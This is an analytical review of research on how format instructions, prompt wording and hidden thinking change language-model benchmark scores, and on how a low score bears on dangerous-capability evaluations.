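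The code-review case resembles the answer-only instruction in that the prompt asks for one thing and the scorer rewards another. But in code review the newer model still finds the bugs and only leaves some out of its report, so an evaluator could fix the score by counting only serious bugs. When a model skips its reasoning, no change in scoring can recover an answer it never worked out.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its current models, lists "JSON output on reasoning tasks" among the differences between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5, but the entry doesn't indicate whether the newer model handles it better or worse. Anthropic also writes that newer models can reliably match complex schemas when prompted to, which supports the premise that compliance with formats has risen.

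All this guidance reports companies' experience with their own models rather than controlled experiments, and none of the passages on literal reading gives scores with and without an instruction. A company also has some reason to prefer "the model now follows your prompt more faithfully" to "the model got worse" as an explanation for a lower score. The first explanation may well be correct, but a customer who sees recall fall would need to change the prompt and test again to find out. Anthropic tells developers to check any advice about one model against their own tests before using it with another.

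### When the instruction doesn't reach the reasoning

An answer-only instruction may do little harm to some of the newest models, however faithfully they follow it. Thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic reports that at medium effort and above, Fable 5.2 still thought when told to answer directly without deliberating.

Default settings can make this hard to notice. According to Anthropic, when a developer's request doesn't mention thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers without it, while Sonnet 5 uses it where the question seems to need it. An evaluator who sent both models the same answer-only prompt would be comparing direct answers from Sonnet 4.6 with answers from Sonnet 5 that often followed hidden reasoning. Part of any improvement would come from the change of default, and the evaluator couldn't tell how much from the scores alone.

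A prompt can also ask for both a strict structure and reasoning. Google Cloud's *Instruct the model to explain its reasoning* includes an example prompt that requests JSON with the final answer in one field and the thinking steps in another. A model that follows this instruction has to write out some reasoning, but the prompt names the answer field first. A model that took this as the required order would answer before reasoning, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in the JSON-mode experiment of Tam and colleagues.

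### Small models that do the task and ignore the instruction

This argument can explain why format instructions lower scores more in stronger models only if stronger models also follow instructions more closely. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested this in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* with five Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They changed familiar tasks by telling each model to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a word problem. A model that ignored the change would give the ordinary correct answer.

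Results on RACE-M, a reading test for middle-school pupils, change greatly with model size. The figures are averages over three wordings of the instruction, except in the last column, which gives the standard deviation across those wordings.

| Model | Chose the correct option when asked for it (%) | Chose the correct option when asked for a wrong one (%) | Spread of the latter across wordings (points) |
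|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70.2 | 69.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 81.1 | 80.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 90.6 | 74.9 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92.8 | 24.6 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 95.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

The instruction to choose a wrong answer had almost no effect on the smallest model. To separate instruction-following from lack of knowledge, Farajidizaji and Raina looked only at questions a model answered correctly under the normal instruction. On these, the smallest model still gave the correct option 95.7% of the time when asked for a wrong one, compared with 4.2% for the largest.

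These results also show that the effect of wording depends on whether the instruction's meaning changes or only its phrasing. Reversing the instruction changed the largest model's choices by 91 points and the smallest model's by about one, so a change in meaning matters far more for the better instruction-follower. But rephrasing the same instruction had the greatest effect on the models in the middle, which obeyed only some of the time. On 197 sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model ignored the request for the opposite sentiment 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three wordings, so one wording must have almost always worked and another mostly failed. The 27-billion-parameter model's standard deviation on the same test was about one point.

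Better instruction-following should make a model more sensitive to the content of a request and less sensitive to its wording. The compliance argument depends only on the first effect, because an instruction to omit reasoning changes the content of the request, and a capable model will respond to that change.

Compliance didn't increase steadily with model size. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, the 9-billion-parameter model returned the undoubled answer to 5% of the problems it could solve, but the 27-billion model did so on 18%. The smaller models' figures on this test mean little, because the 2-billion model solved only about 11 of the 180 problems to begin with. The measure is also lenient on arithmetic, since a model that tries to double the answer but miscalculates counts as having complied.

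A bigger limitation is that the experiment didn't test answer formats. The multiple-choice prompts told the model to return only a letter, but Farajidizaji and Raina read the answer from the probabilities of the four letters, so the model couldn't ignore the instruction and explain its answer. In Lim and Lim's tests, where models could ignore it, the larger Qwen models complied more than the small ones but the larger Llama models complied less, so size alone doesn't reliably predict whether a model will follow this instruction.

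### Base models and instruction-tuned models

If format requirements lower scores because models follow instructions better, instruction tuning should increase the loss. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions and also tested a tuned Phi-3, all with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They conclude that constrained decoding often helps base models but frequently lowers the accuracy of tuned models on tasks that require writing an answer.

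Their main test was SQuAD, in which a model uses a passage to answer a question. The required format was a JSON object with a single answer field. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, from free-form to constrained answers.

| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +17.1 | −2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | +6.8 | −7.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | −17.3 | −10.4 |
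| DeepSeek | −22.6 | −11.3 |
| OLMo 7B | −34.0 | −8.8 |
| Phi-3 | not tested | −9.6 |

All six instruction-tuned models lost accuracy with the format, but three of the five base models lost more than any tuned model did. The average loss was 10 points for base models and 8 for tuned ones. The base models' results were more erratic, but the comparison doesn't show that instruction tuning made the format more harmful.

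The scoring may explain some of the base models' large losses. Schall and de Melo counted an answer as correct if it contained the right phrase anywhere, which favours a model that rambles or copies part of the passage. They limited answers to 64 tokens to prevent this, but that is enough for a couple of sentences. In free form, the base versions of DeepSeek and OLMo scored 8 and 13 points higher than their tuned versions, which would be surprising if the test measured only how well they answered questions.

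Their conclusion fits better with the results on a second test, IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding a punctuation mark. With JSON enforced, all six tuned models followed fewer instructions, losing 9 to 32 points, while two of the five base models improved substantially and the other three lost 7 points or less. However, some of the test's instructions concern formatting and may conflict with the JSON. The base models also had less room to drop, since they followed only 3% to 34% of the instructions in free form. In JSON, all five followed between 26% and 31%. Such similar scores from such different starting points suggest that almost any short answer satisfies about a quarter of the instructions.

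In the comparison that bears most directly on this view, the software enforced JSON but the prompt didn't mention it. Mistral's base model fell from 71.5% to 4.6% on SQuAD, and the five base models lost 41 points on average. The tuned models lost an average of 6 points, nearly all of it from one model, OLMo. The wording of the prompt affected the models without instruction tuning far more. A tuned model can probably fill in an answer field without an explanation of what goes there, whereas a base model relies on the prompt to show what text should come next.

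None of these results tests the compliance argument directly. Constrained decoding makes every model comply with the format, so *c* is 1 for all of them, and any difference in how much their scores drop must come from how well they answer within the format. SQuAD questions also need little reasoning, because the answer is a phrase in the passage. A better test would request the format without enforcing it, use questions that need several steps, and record which models skipped the steps.

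### Answers that shrink when a prompt bans commas

*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) provides stronger evidence of a difference between base and tuned models. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues asked models 40 ordinary questions, such as how gradient descent works, and added small restrictions to the prompt, including bans on commas, bullet points and the word "the". None of the restrictions required a shorter answer.

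The answers still became much shorter. When the prompt banned commas, the average answer from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 685 tokens to 297. GPT-4o then compared restricted and unrestricted answers side by side and rated how comprehensive they were. The ratings below are averages over all eight restrictions, two of which combined two bans each.

| Model | Change in comprehensiveness (%) | Comparisons that the unrestricted answer won (%) |
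|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, tuned | −17 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | −26 | 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | −31 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | −48 | 100 |

For the base versions of the three open-weight models, by contrast, the comparisons split fairly evenly. The unrestricted answer won between 45% and 59% of them, and Qwen's base model was rated slightly more comprehensive with the restrictions than without them.

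The tuned models could usually write a full answer without the banned word or punctuation mark. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let them answer freely and then rewrite the text under a ban on commas or "the", Llama kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when the ban was in the first prompt. Mistral's figure rose from 52% to 91% and Qwen's from 13% to 59%. Two-pass generation has had similar success with JSON. The results suggest that the ban changed how the models approached the answer more than what they were able to write.

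The researchers offer further evidence, though it is weak, that the models plan a short answer in advance. They trained a simple statistical model to predict the length of an answer from the language model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. It explained 51% to 93% of the variation in length for the tuned models and none for the base models. But the prompts mixed questions with and without bans, and a ban makes tuned models' answers shorter. A predictor that only detected the ban would therefore do well, and would do best for the model whose answers shrank most, which is the pattern the researchers found. For Qwen, their predictor already explained 77% of the variation at the earliest layer tested.

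Literal obedience doesn't explain why the answers shrank either, since a model that did exactly what the prompt asked would have given the same explanation without commas. The tuned models usually avoided the banned items, but they also dropped material they hadn't been asked to drop. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning teaches a few standard templates for a good answer, and that a model falls back on a minimal reply when a ban rules out the punctuation or words those templates depend on. If so, tuning makes models more sensitive to wording as a side effect, and training them to follow instructions more precisely might fix this.

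It is also unclear how far the result applies to benchmark scores, because the judge rated comprehensiveness, and a less comprehensive answer can still be correct. On the mathematics questions of a standard chat benchmark, where a short answer is often enough, the bans made no real difference to Llama's ratings but cut Qwen's by half. All the models are small or date from 2024. The researchers contrast GPT-4o mini's result with Lee and colleagues' finding that closed models mostly maintain their performance under format instructions. But Lee and colleagues tested different, newer closed models, and GPT-4o mini lost accuracy when answering in JSON in Fan's tests. The difference may come from the generation of the models rather than the kind of instruction.

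### The short answers that helped

Hakim's experiment challenges the view that obeying a request for brevity lowers accuracy. The word limit raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points and lowered the small models' by only 3. In the formula, *d* was higher than *r* for the large models, so complying raised their accuracy, and the models that complied most had the most to gain. The result is therefore compatible with the idea that wording matters more to better instruction-followers, but here the instruction helped them.

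The size of this gain is hard to interpret because of how Hakim chose the problems. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks and selected the 115 on which small models did better than large ones on average. Three small models and four large ones then answered these problems again. Without a length limit, the small models got 84.4% right and the large ones 40.2%. With the limit, the gap shrank from 44 points to 15.

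If an evaluator selects problems because a model failed on them, the model will almost certainly do better on them under different conditions. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. With any prompt, it gets the same 750 right and the same 150 wrong, and each prompt gives it an even chance on each of the other 100. Its expected accuracy is therefore 80% with any prompt. Now suppose the evaluator collects the 200 questions it got wrong with prompt A. About 50 of them are from the uncertain group, and the model will get about 25 of those right with prompt B. Prompt B seems to have raised accuracy on the 200 questions from 0% to 12.5%, although it is no better than prompt A.

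Hakim's software always picked the most probable token, so repeating the original prompt would have reproduced roughly the same failures. Only the new prompts gave the large models a real opportunity to correct them. To estimate the effect of brevity itself, Hakim could have applied the word limit to the other 1,370 problems too, or included a control prompt that changed the wording without limiting the length.

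Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain everything. The same selection favoured problems on which small models had been lucky, so their accuracy should have fallen under a new prompt, but it fell by only 3 points. The word limit itself may have helped the large models. Hakim thinks long answers lead them into errors.

Scoring errors are another possible cause. On 28 selected questions from ARC-Easy, an elementary science test, the large models trailed the small ones by 71 points without a word limit and by 19 with one. Models with up to 405 billion parameters can probably answer school science questions that models with 2 or 3 billion can. A program that scored long answers incorrectly would produce the same pattern, and a word limit would prevent many of those errors.

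Hakim also reports that the large models overtook the small ones on mathematics and science once they had to be brief. This result comes from only 13 selected problems from GSM8K and 11 from the science part of MMLU, too few to support a conclusion about either subject.

The answer-only prompt is closer to the instruction in the compliance argument. Hakim reports that it lowered accuracy for both small and large models, and takes this as a sign that some reasoning is useful. The gap between them narrowed to 8 points, so the small models must have lost more than the large ones, compared with either the word limit or no limit. If large models followed the instruction more closely and reasoning helped both groups equally, the large models should have lost more. But the way the problems were selected favors the opposite result, because it inflated the small models' starting score and depressed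 the large models'. These 115 problems therefore can't show whether closer instruction-following made the loss larger.

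## Whether stronger models are more or less sensitive to prompts

Fan's theory of spare capacity implies that stronger models lose less accuracy when a prompt requires a format, while the compliance argument implies that they can lose more. Research on how prompt sensitivity changes with capability is relevant, but most of it measures something slightly different from this loss of accuracy.

### Rewording a request and changing it

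A prompt can change in its wording or in what it asks the model to do, even when the question stays the same. "Respond with only the letter" and "Give just the letter of the correct option" make the same request, so if a model scores differently with the two, something is wrong with the model or with the scoring. "Explain your reasoning, then give the letter" is a different request, and a model that follows instructions well should respond differently to it.

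A better model could therefore react less to wording and still lose more accuracy when an instruction stops it from reasoning. Suppose that written reasoning adds 30 points to the accuracy of each of three models, and an evaluator words the answer-only instruction in two ways. If the loss is the compliance rate multiplied by those 30 points, the results might look like this:

| Invented model | Compliance with wording A (%) | Compliance with wording B (%) | Loss with A (points) | Loss with B (points) | Gap between wordings (points) |
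|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 | 10 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Middling | 20 | 80 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Strong | 97 | 99 | 29.1 | 29.7 | 0.6 |

The strong model's accuracy hardly changes between the two wordings, but it drops the most of the three when either wording replaces free-form answers. A researcher could therefore call this model the most robust or the most sensitive, depending on the comparison. Farajidizaji and Raina found roughly this pattern in real models, where rephrasing an instruction mattered most for mid-sized models and reversing it mattered most for the largest.

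Most studies of prompt sensitivity compare different wordings or layouts of the same request. They show how stable a model's score is, but give only indirect evidence of how much a format instruction lowers accuracy.

### Findings from 2023 and 2024

Early work found that small changes in prompt layout could have large effects on scores. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only layout details, such as capital letters, the punctuation after a label and the numbering of options. They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

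The score gaps between prompt layouts persisted with larger models, worked examples and instruction tuning. Layout could also change which model scored higher. In 14% of cases where either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a different layout.

These results have limited generality. The evidence on instruction tuning comes from a single pair of models, Falcon 7B and its tuned version. Sclar and colleagues also scored most answers by comparing the probabilities of the permitted options, a kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues later found to exaggerate sensitivity.

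A year later, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, found that newer models were less sensitive to prompt format. They wrote the same prompts in plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON, and gave them to two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4. Across seven tests, the median gap between the best and worst format was about 11 points for each GPT-3.5 model and 7 for each GPT-4 model.

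But a GPT-4 model had the largest gap. It solved 76% of the programming problems in HumanEval with a plain-text prompt and 22% with a JSON prompt. A drop that large could have come from code that the scoring program couldn't run rather than from worse programming.

Another measure used by He and colleagues has a similar weakness. They report that GPT-3.5 gave identical responses to the Markdown and JSON versions of MMLU questions 16% of the time, while GPT-4's figures were above 50%. But GPT-3.5 scored 50% with one layout and 60% with the other. Even if its two sets of answers had been unrelated, both would have been correct, and so would have matched, on about 30% of the questions. The comparison therefore probably counted the same option written in a different form as a different answer.

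In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked at individual questions instead of total scores. They gave eight open-weight models 12 versions of each prompt. For each question, they calculated the share of the 66 possible prompt pairs in which the model was right with one prompt and wrong with the other. A question scores 0.17 if the model answers it correctly with 11 of the 12 prompts, and 0.55 if it answers correctly with 6.

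*ProSA* reports mixed results by model size, although its abstract states that larger models are more robust. Llama 3 70B was the least sensitive to prompts, followed by two of the smallest models, InternLM2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The Qwen1.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters were about equally sensitive. Size made a clearer difference when the prompt included worked examples, which stabilized the larger Qwen models more than the smaller ones.

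### Why accurate models look steadier

On the easier tests in *ProSA*, sensitivity fell almost linearly as accuracy rose. Some of that relationship is arithmetic. If changing the prompt redrew every answer at random, with the model's usual chance of success, a model that is right half the time would give one right and one wrong answer to 50% of the questions. A model that is right 90% of the time would do so on only 18% (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The second model would look much less sensitive, even though the change of prompt affected both models in the same way.

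Benchmark difficulty matters for every claim that prompt sensitivity disappears as models improve, because a strong model on an old benchmark has few questions left on which wording could make a difference. In the human ratings that Hua and colleagues collected, changing the prompt template altered far more verdicts on GPQA than on the easier ARC-Challenge. A fair comparison between a weak and a strong model would test each one on questions that are equally hard for it.

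Zhuo and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this. Models were less sensitive to prompt wording when they gave the correct answer a high probability. If a model strongly favours the correct option, a small shift in probability caused by the wording won't change which option ranks first. Improved models would then be less sensitive on questions they have mastered, but might remain just as sensitive on questions they can barely answer.

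### Ten versions of each instruction

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They used a language model to write nine variants of each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, an instruction-following test. Three variants rephrased the prompt, three added a compatible instruction, and three slightly changed the requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

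A model gets credit for a group of prompts only if it meets the requirement in all of them. The table compares GPT-5, the most reliable model, with Qwen3-0.6B, which had the largest relative drop.

| Prompts the model had to satisfy | GPT-5 (%) | Qwen3-0.6B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9 | 58.0 |
| Original and three rephrasings | 90.4 | 41.4 |
| Original and three with a changed requirement or task | 88.7 | 34.2 |
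| Original and three with an added instruction | 86.5 | 33.3 |
| All ten | 78.4 | 22.2 |

The second row isolates the effect of wording. GPT-5 failed at least one rephrasing for 6% of the prompts it had originally satisfied, compared with 29% for Qwen3-0.6B. This is good evidence that a very capable model reacts less to rewording than a very small one. GPT-5's higher starting score does not directly produce the difference, because each figure covers only prompts the model had already satisfied. However, the small model may have passed a larger share of its prompts by luck.

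Between those extremes, training mattered as well as size. Llama 3.3 70B satisfied all ten prompts in 71.0% of cases, compared with 57.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model of the same size. Qwen3-14B was more reliable than Qwen3-32B, even though the larger model did better on the original prompts.

Dong and colleagues checked only whether an output met the stated requirement, not how good the answer was, so a model could pass by writing exactly 400 words of nonsense. Their study therefore measures how steady the compliance rate is, but not how much complying lowers accuracy.

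### Equivalent wordings of a word limit

A later experiment makes the trend look much less smooth. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked 13 models for short answers with an exact number of words: 5, 8, 10 or 12. They used 100 tasks, ran every prompt three times and changed only the sentence that stated the limit. These are results for six of the models, with N standing for the number of words:

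| Model | "Answer using exactly N words" (%) | "Avoid using any number of words other than N" (%) | "Use no word count except N" (%) | Gap between best and worst of six wordings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 78.3 | 24.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.7 | 42.7 | 32.3 | 31.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3 | 40.0 | 41.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.0 | 21.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.7 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 49.7 |
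| Mistral Small | 23.7 | 9.3 | 4.0 | 19.7 |

Claude Opus 4.8 followed the plain instruction best and also had the largest gap. Zhan and colleagues had earlier tested it with a different set of six wordings, and its compliance stayed between 78% and 82%, the narrowest range of the 11 models in their main analysis. (They left out two Gemini models whose saved outputs were too short for a useful comparison.) Opus 4.8 can therefore rank as the steadiest or the least steady model, depending on which wordings the researchers use.

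Sensitivity can also appear to grow with capability when losses are measured in points, but shrink when they are measured as percentages. Mistral Small's compliance fell only 20 points between its best and worst wordings, but its best score was below 24, so it lost 83%. Opus 4.8 lost 57 points, or 70%. By percentage, the weakest models usually lost the most, although Haiku 4.5 lost 93% and Sonnet 4.6 only 31%.

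Negative phrasing does not explain the collapses. In a separate run, Opus 4.8 fell from 80.7% to 35.7% when an entirely positive instruction put the number at the end ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N"). Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 hardly changed. People generally understood the odder wordings. Five human judges read every form they assessed as a demand for exactly N words at least 90% of the time. "Use no word count except N" was among the less clear, at 90%, so a small part of the drop with that wording could reflect ambiguity.

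Results varied less when the requirements were looser, and in those cases the stronger model in a family usually looked steadier. When any answer of 8 to 12 words was acceptable, Sonnet 4.6's compliance stayed between 98.7% and 100% across three wordings, while Haiku 4.5's still varied by 24 points. When the prompt required one particular word to appear exactly once, GPT-4o mini fell from 70% to 9% under the "avoid" wording, while both Claude models stayed within three points of their original scores.

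A model can also appear insensitive to prompt wording because it fails with every version. Zhan and colleagues asked six models for JSON with specified fields and rejected anything that did not parse. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% with all three wordings, probably because they surrounded the JSON with markup or extra text. GPT-4o mini's score ranged from 7% to 55% depending on the wording. Measured by the gap between best and worst scores, GPT-4o mini is extremely sensitive and the two Claude models are perfectly robust, but GPT-4o mini would be more useful to a developer because the Claude models produced no usable answers.

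The models probably wrote these answers without hidden thinking. Zhan and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.5 and limited every output to 120 tokens. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the three Claude models in the test think only if a developer's request turns thinking on. A model can write a sentence of exactly 12 words much more easily if it can draft the sentence, count the words and try again, so the same models might be more accurate and more consistent with thinking enabled.

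### Many rules and long documents

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) compares two slightly newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with Haiku 4.5 and two open-weight Qwen models. Eliav varied the layout of the prompt but not the form of the answer, so the study tests sensitivity to presentation.

In the first experiment, the models had to write an essay while following 10 to 160 rules. With 10 rules, Sonnet 5 followed all of them in 94% of its essays and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 92%. With 40 rules, those figures fell to 24% and 31%, and with 80, every model was at or near zero. The number of rules mattered far more than their layout.

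The two newest models had similar scores, but layout affected them very differently. Sonnet 5 followed about the same share of the 80 rules whether they were in plain text, continuous prose or a table. Gemini 3.5 Flash's share was 11 points lower in prose and 15 points lower in a table than in plain text. Many of its failed responses contained only what seemed to be the end of an internal check of the rules, with no essay. A trend in general ability would not predict a fault like this, which is specific to one model.

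The second experiment tested how well models recalled facts from an invented encyclopedia, presented in four layouts and at lengths of up to 512,000 tokens. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model recalled at least 98% of the facts in every layout. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku 4.5 recalled 38% from plain text and 82–87% from the other three layouts. Sonnet 5 first showed a marked gap between its best and worst layouts at 256,000 tokens. The gap was 12 points at that length and 20 points at 512,000.

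Each of these figures comes from only 20 questions asked three times, and three-quarters of Sonnet 5's errors in one layout at the longest length were refusals to answer. Even so, the pattern is closer to Fan's view than to a simple rise or fall in sensitivity with capability. The stronger model is steady over a wider range of difficulty, and layout begins to matter as the task approaches the model's limit.

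None of these experiments includes later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5. Results for earlier models may not predict how these models behave, because developers can no longer turn off hidden thinking in the later ones.

### What hidden thinking changes

Lee and colleagues found that answer formats lowered scores only slightly when models did hidden thinking before both the formatted and the free-form answers. The dispute about stronger models may therefore matter less as more of them think by default.

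A model whose thinking is "always on" can still answer some questions without thinking first. Anthropic explains that its models decide how much to think based on the difficulty of the request and the effort setting, and answer easier questions directly. Fable 5.2 is an exception because it thinks before almost every reply at high effort and above. For Opus 5.5, an answer-only instruction could still cause errors on questions that look easy but need several steps. In a free-form answer, the model might catch such a mistake while writing out its working.

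Some methods of getting structured output also skip the thinking stage. According to Anthropic, when a developer forces a model to call a particular function, the response begins with the call and contains no thinking. This applies even to models such as Sonnet 5 that think by default. Fan's largest loss came from a forced call by a model without hidden thinking, and a newer model could have the same problem. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 do not support forced calls.

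In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can follow formatting rules in their hidden reasoning when a prompt explicitly asks them to. They gave six open-weight models 300 questions, each with a rule such as a word limit, a required language or a ban on commas. The rule applied to the reasoning in one condition and to the visible answer in the other.

On average, the models followed the rule in 57.3% of visible answers but only 15.6% of reasoning texts. No model ever wrote its reasoning in JSON or in capital letters when asked, so a request for JSON in the final answer alone is unlikely to make a model use JSON in its hidden reasoning.

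Prompts can still influence hidden reasoning in other ways. All six models followed the language rule in at least 27% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 followed it every time. The results also do not show whether the newest closed models behave the same way. Kwon and colleagues had to leave closed models out because their developers do not release the full reasoning, and Anthropic still returns only a summary.

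Reasoning also affects whether a model follows the required format. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, told models to think step by step and then scored their final answers on IFEval. Compliance fell in all but one of the models. Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0% and Llama 3.1 70B from 85.6% to 77.3%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most compliant model, fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

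The researchers read the outputs and concluded that reasoning helped with structural rules, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual demands about words or letters. It hurt when a model focused on the content and forgot a simple limit, or added a helpful remark that broke a rule. An instruction to reply with *only* a letter seems vulnerable to such remarks.

Dong and colleagues found that more reasoning effort usually made models more reliable across reworded instructions, with GPT-5-mini gaining the most, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. Training may partly explain why these results differ from those of *When Thinking Fails*. A developer can train a reasoning model to return to the user's instructions at the end of its thinking, whereas an older model that is only asked to think step by step may lose track of them.

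Hidden thinking makes answers without visible working more accurate, and it can also raise or lower the chance that the model follows the required format. If the scorer accepts a correct answer in any form, the gain in accuracy matters more, and the format instruction should lower scores only slightly. A scorer that accepts only a bare letter, however, marks a correct answer wrong if the model adds a sentence, so thinking could increase the measured loss if it makes the model follow the format less often.

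### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The existing studies vary too many things at once. Fan's four models differed in training as well as capability. Lee and colleagues came close to what is needed by varying format and thinking separately and recording compliance. But they tested at most two sizes from any one generation of a model family, and all their formats allowed written reasoning.

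A better experiment would use one model family in many sizes, such as Qwen3, which lets researchers switch thinking on and off. Every model would answer the same questions in three formats: free form, answer only, and JSON with a reasoning field. Each format instruction would have several wordings that human readers judge equivalent. The researchers would test every combination with and without hidden thinking, and allow enough tokens for every answer to finish.

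For every answer, they would record whether it was correct in any form, whether it followed the format and whether it contained written reasoning. A single total score would hide the differences between the four views, which make distinct predictions about the runs without thinking:

| View | Format cost as models get larger | Answers that become wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The request disrupts reasoning | No fixed trend | Those with shortened or redirected reasoning |
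| Measurement error | Close to zero at every size | Almost none, once the scorer accepts any correct form |
| Spare capacity | Falls | Those to questions the model can only just solve |
| Compliance | Rises if larger models comply more | Those that leave out the reasoning as instructed |

The runs with thinking would do less to distinguish the views, because all the views are consistent with a small drop in score when the model reasons before answering. Those runs would show how much of the problem remains for models that people now use.

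The equivalent wordings can be used to estimate how following the instruction affects accuracy. Comparing the answers that followed it with those that ignored it would be misleading, because a model may comply mainly on easy questions. Suppose that wording A produces 40% compliance and a score of 70%, while wording B produces 90% compliance and a score of 55%. Compliance rises by 50 points and the score falls by 15, so following the instruction lowers accuracy by 15 / 0.5 = 30 points on the questions where the wording changed whether the model complied. This holds only if the wording affects accuracy through compliance alone, which the researchers could check by trying other pairs of wordings.

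A fixed set of questions will contain the fewest hard ones for the largest model, which will therefore have the least opportunity to lose accuracy. The researchers could add a second set for each model size, on which that model scores about 60% in free form. They would have to use a separate run to select these questions, because selecting them by the results of the main experiment would introduce the regression to the mean that complicates Hakim's findings.

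The experiment would also have to be large. In the data from Lee and colleagues, about 26% of answers changed between right and wrong when the format changed. At that rate, with one answer per question in each format, researchers would need about 1,300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point loss. They would need about twice as many to detect a 4-point difference between two models' losses.

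Only the developers could run the full design on the strongest Claude models, because half of the conditions require thinking to be off and outsiders can't turn it off in those models. Researchers can turn it off in Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below, but these models come from different generations, so a difference in their prompt sensitivity might come from training rather than capability.

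## What a benchmark score means when wording changes it

Qwen-2.5-32B scored far higher on GSM8K when Kurtulush let it write out its steps than when it had to answer almost at once. Each score measures what the model did with a particular prompt. People who quote benchmark scores usually want to know what a model *can* do, so they need some reason to think the prompt let the model perform as well as it can.

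Part of the difficulty is noise, or variation that averages out over many measurements. If ten phrasings of the same request give scores between 78% and 82%, an evaluator can take the average. The other part is validity, or whether a test measures what the evaluator intended to measure. Averaging over ten phrasings of "give only the number" would precisely measure how well a model does arithmetic without written steps, but the evaluator may have wanted to measure its arithmetic ability in general.

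Adding questions solves neither problem. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats each prompt as a random draw from all the equivalent prompts an evaluator might have written. With N questions and V prompts, and leaving out several further terms, the variance of a score is

variance = σ²(questions) / N + σ²(prompts) / V

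Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% and its score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one prompt, the standard error is 3.5 points for 500 questions and still 3.1 points for 5,000. An evaluator who ignored the variation between prompts would report standard errors of 1.8 and 0.6 points, and so would be more overconfident about the larger test.

*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a related distinction between accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. But both measures concern the choice of questions, and an evaluator could estimate either one very precisely while using a prompt that stops the model from reasoning.

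### How much a low score proves

A high score on new and difficult questions is good evidence that a model can answer them, provided it couldn't have guessed or memorised the answers. A low score is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have followed an instruction to skip its reasoning, run out of tokens, or given correct answers that the scorer missed.

One way to define a model's capability on a test is as the highest average score it would get with any prompt that doesn't give away the answers. Apart from noise, the score with any single such prompt is then a lower bound on capability. Evaluators use *elicitation* to mean raising that bound by improving prompts, settings and tools.

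The gap matters most when a test is supposed to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, such as planning a cyberattack. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have the skill or lack it, and that a model without the skill fails the test 98% of the time. If the prompt also makes 40% of the models with the skill fail, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the skill only from 50% to 29%. Better elicitation might reduce that 40% to 5%, in which case a failure would lower the probability to about 5%.

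People who want to misuse a model can ignore the benchmark's answer format and try as many prompts as they like. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives this as a reason for its work on elicitation. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, evaluators who skip elicitation may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The methods included giving the model tools and choosing the best of several answers, so the result doesn't show the effect of changing the answer format alone.

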